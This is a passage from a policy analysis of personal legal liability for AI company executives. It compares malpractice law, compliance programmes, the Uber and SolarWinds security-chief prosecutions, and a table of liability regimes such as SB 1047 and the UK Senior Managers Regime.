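Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) examined more than 100 pieces of evidence in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, which a hospital association funded. They concluded that limits on damages for pain and suffering generally reduced treatment without harming patients, and sometimes increased the supply of doctors. The evidence on testing was mixed, and one study found that spending on scans rose after states limited damages.

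Zabinski and Black reached a different conclusion. Public Citizen's *The relationship between medical-malpractice caps, patient safety, and tort law* describes their study of hospitals in five states that capped damages. Preventable injuries in those hospitals were more common after the caps, according to *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022), a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Their study counted hospital mistakes, which a cautious doctor can often prevent, while many of the other studies counted deaths, which depend mostly on how ill the patients were. Liability may therefore prevent some mistakes while also leading doctors to order many useless scans.

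Defensive medicine is probably wasteful partly because lawsuits hit careful doctors as well as careless ones. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite figures showing that 31% of American doctors have been sued and that over 70% of those suits ended without payment. Insurance covers most of the money, but every suit takes up the doctor's time, causes stress and harms their reputation. When careful people face much of the same threat as careless ones, they gain less by taking care and more by looking careful. A law that punished AI executives only for lying would hit careful people less often, so it should produce less defensive behaviour than malpractice law does.

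### Programmes that only look effective

Some companies run compliance programmes of codes, training courses and hotlines mainly to impress a court, much as doctors order unnecessary scans to protect themselves from lawsuits. American law encourages this by reducing a company's liability if its programme is "effective". Judges can easily count training sessions, but they can hardly tell whether the training improved anyone's behaviour. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* argued in 2003 that there was little evidence such programmes reduce misconduct and growing evidence that they do not.

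Enforcement can have a similar effect without a formal discount. Yockey (2012) complained that American policy on foreign bribery led companies to build static programmes that could not keep up as corruption changed. AI changes faster than bribery, so a safety checklist that a court once accepted could go out of date within months.

Fieldwork on workplace safety by Silbey and a co-author found that staff saw the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending on their expertise, their authority and how long they had dealt with it. Laboratory staff might therefore take a safety programme seriously while executives treat it as a formality. This research describes attitudes and does not count accidents. South Korea provides a closer test of whether liability reduces risk. Safety budgets there grew after the 2022 law, but the best study found no significant fall in deaths.

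Personal liability sometimes changes more than paperwork. Between 1986 and 2002, all 50 American states reduced the risk of lawsuits for outside directors. Basu and Liang (2019), in *Director–Liability–Reduction Laws and Conditional Conservatism*, found that companies then became less inclined to record bad news sooner than good news. Directors who feared lawsuits had apparently been pressing for more cautious accounts.

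New England's bank presidents are the clearest case of liability producing real caution. They owed money if the bank failed, however well they had documented their decisions, so keeping records to defend themselves was no use. Choosing a rule for AI is difficult because a harm-based rule like theirs leaves executives nothing to gain from paperwork but only weakly deters rare disasters, while executives can satisfy a conduct-based rule with paperwork alone.

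### The compliance chief's dilemma

Mark Taylor, who once ran financial crime compliance for Goldman Sachs in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, wants Britain to stop holding compliance chiefs personally liable. Comsure's *End Personal Liability for Compliance Chiefs and MLROs* (2026) summarises an interview in which Taylor said the present rules make compliance chiefs' decisions "brittle". A compliance chief who could lose their career over one customer will tend to refuse every doubtful customer, or follow the procedure to the letter. Taylor argues the pressure to take risks comes from the business, so the chief executive should answer for those risks.

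Taylor runs a compliance consultancy, offered no measurements, and conceded that the regime "focuses the mind", but the argument is still plausible for AI. A head of safety who bears the whole risk of a bad release would object to every release, and the chief executive would stop listening.

### Two security chiefs

American authorities have brought cases against two well-known heads of security, with very different results. Joseph Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating an earlier theft of the company's data. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million customers and some 600,000 drivers. According to the Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *United States v. Sullivan* (2025), Sullivan and a group of staff had the hackers sign an agreement that described the theft as research,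 and Uber paid them $100,000. Sullivan did not tell the FTC about the theft, and he approved statements to the agency that Uber's data was encrypted, although the theft had shown that some was not. He later misled Uber's new chief executive, who fired him.

In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the investigation and concealing a felony. Fortune (2022) reported that the case was believed to be the first criminal prosecution of an executive over a data breach. Prosecutors wanted 15 months in prison, but the judge imposed three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. The appeals court upheld the conviction, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (*Order List*, 2026).

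Sullivan had enough power to deserve much of the blame, since he helped draft the agreement and approved the false statements. But he had told Uber's chief executive at the time, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed it. Prosecutors charged no other executive and gave immunity to a company lawyer who knew about the breach and testified. The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict* reports that the judge at the sentencing called Kalanick "at least as culpable as Mr. Sullivan" and asked why he faced no charges, but the prosecutor declined to answer.

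The person who deals with the regulator is probably the easiest to convict, because that person's statements are on record. At an AI company, this will usually be the head of safety or security, even when the chief executive sets the launch date and the budget.

The judge received 186 letters, including one signed by more than 50 security chiefs, and many warned that the case would make their colleagues afraid to do their jobs. He doubted that the writers understood the facts, because Sullivan's crime was concealment. Sullivan's lawyer said that the case had pushed companies towards disclosure. Both claims came from people seeking a lenient sentence, who are not neutral, and neither is backed by a count of what companies did.

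The case against Timothy Brown, the security chief of SolarWinds, was much weaker. In 2023, three years after the company disclosed the attack on its software, the SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown, but nobody above him, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. Brown kept his job throughout the case. A judge threw out most of the claims in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025, as Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues (2025) recount in *SolarWinds Dismissed*. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC said only that it was exercising its discretion.

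Jones Day's *SEC Dismisses Remaining SolarWinds Claims* (2025) reports that the lawsuit alarmed corporate gatekeepers like Brown. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* attributes this to security chiefs' fear of liability for routine internal assessments. A good security team routinely records weaknesses. If any entry can later be used to prove that the team's chief knew a public claim was false, the chief has a reason to keep the entries few and vague. It would be safer to place liability on whoever approves the public claim and to treat the list of weaknesses as a sign of care. It is not yet known how many assessments, if any, companies skipped or softened because of the case.

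### Executives who fear being overtaken

Competition can also weaken the threat of liability. Suppose a hired chief executive holds $400 million of company stock, and taking the precaution delays a model long enough to create a 30% chance that a rival overtakes the company and halves its value. The delay then costs the executive $60 million on average, in addition to the $50 million reward for speed. The total of $110 million exceeds the $100 million threat, so the executive skips a precaution they would otherwise have taken. For a founder with a $10 billion stake, the expected loss from the same delay is $1.5 billion, three times what the hired executive would pay to escape certain imprisonment.

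Competition also makes paperwork more attractive, because lawyers can build a file in a few weeks, while a real precaution may take months. Some executives may sincerely believe that a less careful rival would do more harm by winning, and would accept the risk of prison to do what they think is right.

A law that binds only one country's executives leaves the fear of foreign rivals in place. The law's benefits depend on the kind of risk. If one company stops its models from escaping or being stolen, the world is safer whatever its rivals do. But a precaution that stops a company's model from helping a terrorist make a virus achieves little while a rival abroad sells an equally capable model without it.

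Nobody has studied such a law for AI, and the nearest precedent is the ban on foreign bribery. The United States barred its companies from bribing foreign officials in 1977, about twenty years before most other rich countries agreed to do so. Yockey wrote that gaps in enforcement abroad still caused problems for American companies, but thought that complaints of excessive American enforcement were often exaggerated and that too little enforcement was the greater danger. This is mildly encouraging for a country that acts alone, but a company that refuses to pay a bribe may lose a contract, whereas an AI company may fear losing its whole market. A country with many customers can reduce the disadvantage to its own companies by making the rule a condition of selling there, much as Britain makes approval of some foreign executives a condition of running a bank in London.

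If the law gives every rival's executive the same reason to slow down, the hired chief executive no longer expects to be overtaken. The $50 million reward for speed is then the only reason to break the law, and it is less than the threat, so the executive complies. But executives who expect their rivals to cheat will again fear the $60 million loss from being overtaken, and will cheat too. The same law could therefore produce either general compliance or general evasion, depending on whether rivals can see what the others are doing. Competition law limits agreements between rivals, so executives could not safely settle this among themselves.

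A rule that applied to every company still would not deter the founder. The founder would lose a net $200 million by taking the precaution even without fear of rivals, and would also gain a lead by cheating while the others complied.

### Changing the rules so that paper pays less

Legislators have several ways to make self-protection less rewarding, and each has side effects.

Placing liability on the chief executive, as Taylor suggests, holds the person who gains from an early launch responsible. It would have answered the Uber judge's question. But a chief executive will respond by collecting signatures from subordinates, as chief executives do under Sarbanes-Oxley, and if nobody else is liable, the head of safety has less reason to speak up. Dividing the duties, as British banks do, would be better because the head of safety would still be accountable for reporting the tests honestly.

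Credit for prompt reporting has to be generous to work. Suppose an executive finds that the company skipped a required precaution last year, and staying silent carries a 20% chance of a $500 million penalty. Silence then costs $100 million on average, while confessing without a discount costs the full $500 million, so the discount must bring the penalty below $100 million. If the penalty falls below $50 million, though, executives can profit by skipping the precaution on purpose, collecting the bonus for speed and then confessing. A legislature could prevent this by taking back the bonus and giving credit only for breaches that the executive did not plan and reports within days. Sullivan would have qualified if he had reported the theft in that time, since prosecutors charged him with hiding it, not with letting it happen.

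Protecting internal dissent makes it harder for executives to avoid learning about risks. The law could forbid retaliation and require a written answer to every formal objection, so that warnings reach someone with power. Staff might then file routine objections to protect themselves, and serious ones could be overlooked. Executives might also discourage staff from objecting for fear that the objections would become evidence, as the security chiefs feared after SolarWinds. Treating a reasoned reply as evidence of care would ease that fear, though some replies would then be written mainly for legal protection.

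Outside audits do the most to raise the chance of detection. If they raised it from 20% to 50%, the expected penalty for an executive who skips the precaution would rise from $100 million to $250 million. That would deter even the founder if rivals comply and the lead gained by cheating is worth less than $50 million. Executives could also see from published audits whether rivals were complying. These benefits require auditors to test the models and security themselves. An auditor who only reads the company's documents and depends on the company for next year's fee adds paperwork but does little to improve detection.

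Requiring managers to prove that they took reasonable steps helps when the company holds the evidence, but it rewards record-keeping more directly than any other measure here. China placed the burden of proof on medical providers in 2002, and *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage* connects the change with defensive medicine and overtreatment. The paper is a legal analysis without a comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the overtreatment the rule caused. A narrower rule would require managers to prove only what they did after receiving a specific warning, which would tie the paperwork to a real danger.

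A ban on reimbursing executives' fines stops the company from cancelling the penalty. The usual argument for insurance is that it lets competent people serve without fear of personal loss; *Directors’ and Officers’ Liability Insurance, Independent Director Behavior, and Governance Effect* (2018) presents this argument alongside the case against insurance. The medical evidence weakens the case for full cover, because most American doctors are insured and still practise defensively. A sensible compromise would have executives pay their own fines and let the company pay for their lawyers, since careful executives need lawyers as much as careless ones do.

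None of the nine rules in the table combines all six features, and researchers have measured the effect on risk for only a few of them.

| Rule | Trigger | Fault required | Who is named | Enforcement record | Measured effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 text | False safety certificate | Knowing it was false | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | Never became law | None to measure |
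| Sarbanes-Oxley certificates | False certificate about accounts | Knowledge for the crime, negligence for civil cases | Chief executive and finance chief | Fewer than two dozen SEC actions, 2020 to 2024 | Accounts improved, but certificates may not be the cause |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | Bank breaks a rule in the manager's area | Failure to take reasonable steps | Manager responsible for that area | 2 of 24 FCA cases closed by March 2022 ended in a fine or censure | Surveys favourable, risk not measured |
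| Double liability in US banks | Bank fails | None | Shareholders, often including the president | Regulators collected 41% of what they demanded from shareholders of failed national banks | Distress at just under 29% of banks, against about 37% under limited liability; a smaller study found no gain in cash or capital |
| Delaware oversight duty | Loss to the company after a failure to monitor | Conscious neglect | Directors and officers | No finding of breach after trial in five leading cases | Not measured |
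| US responsible corporate officer doctrine | Unsafe food or drugs shipped | None | Officer with power to prevent it | Rare prosecutions, a few short prison terms | Not measured |
| South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act | Death or serious injury after a breach of safety duties | Willingness to leave the duty undone | Person with real control over the business or its safety | 9 prison terms served among 228 defendants, including companies | No significant fall in deaths or injuries by 2023 |
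| UK Online Safety Act | Company defies the regulator's demand or order | Failure to take reasonable steps, or consent, knowledge or neglect | Named senior manager, or officers | £20,000 fine on 4chan, a company penalty | Not measured |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Work on a banned AI system | Recklessness | Anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys it | Not law | None to measure |
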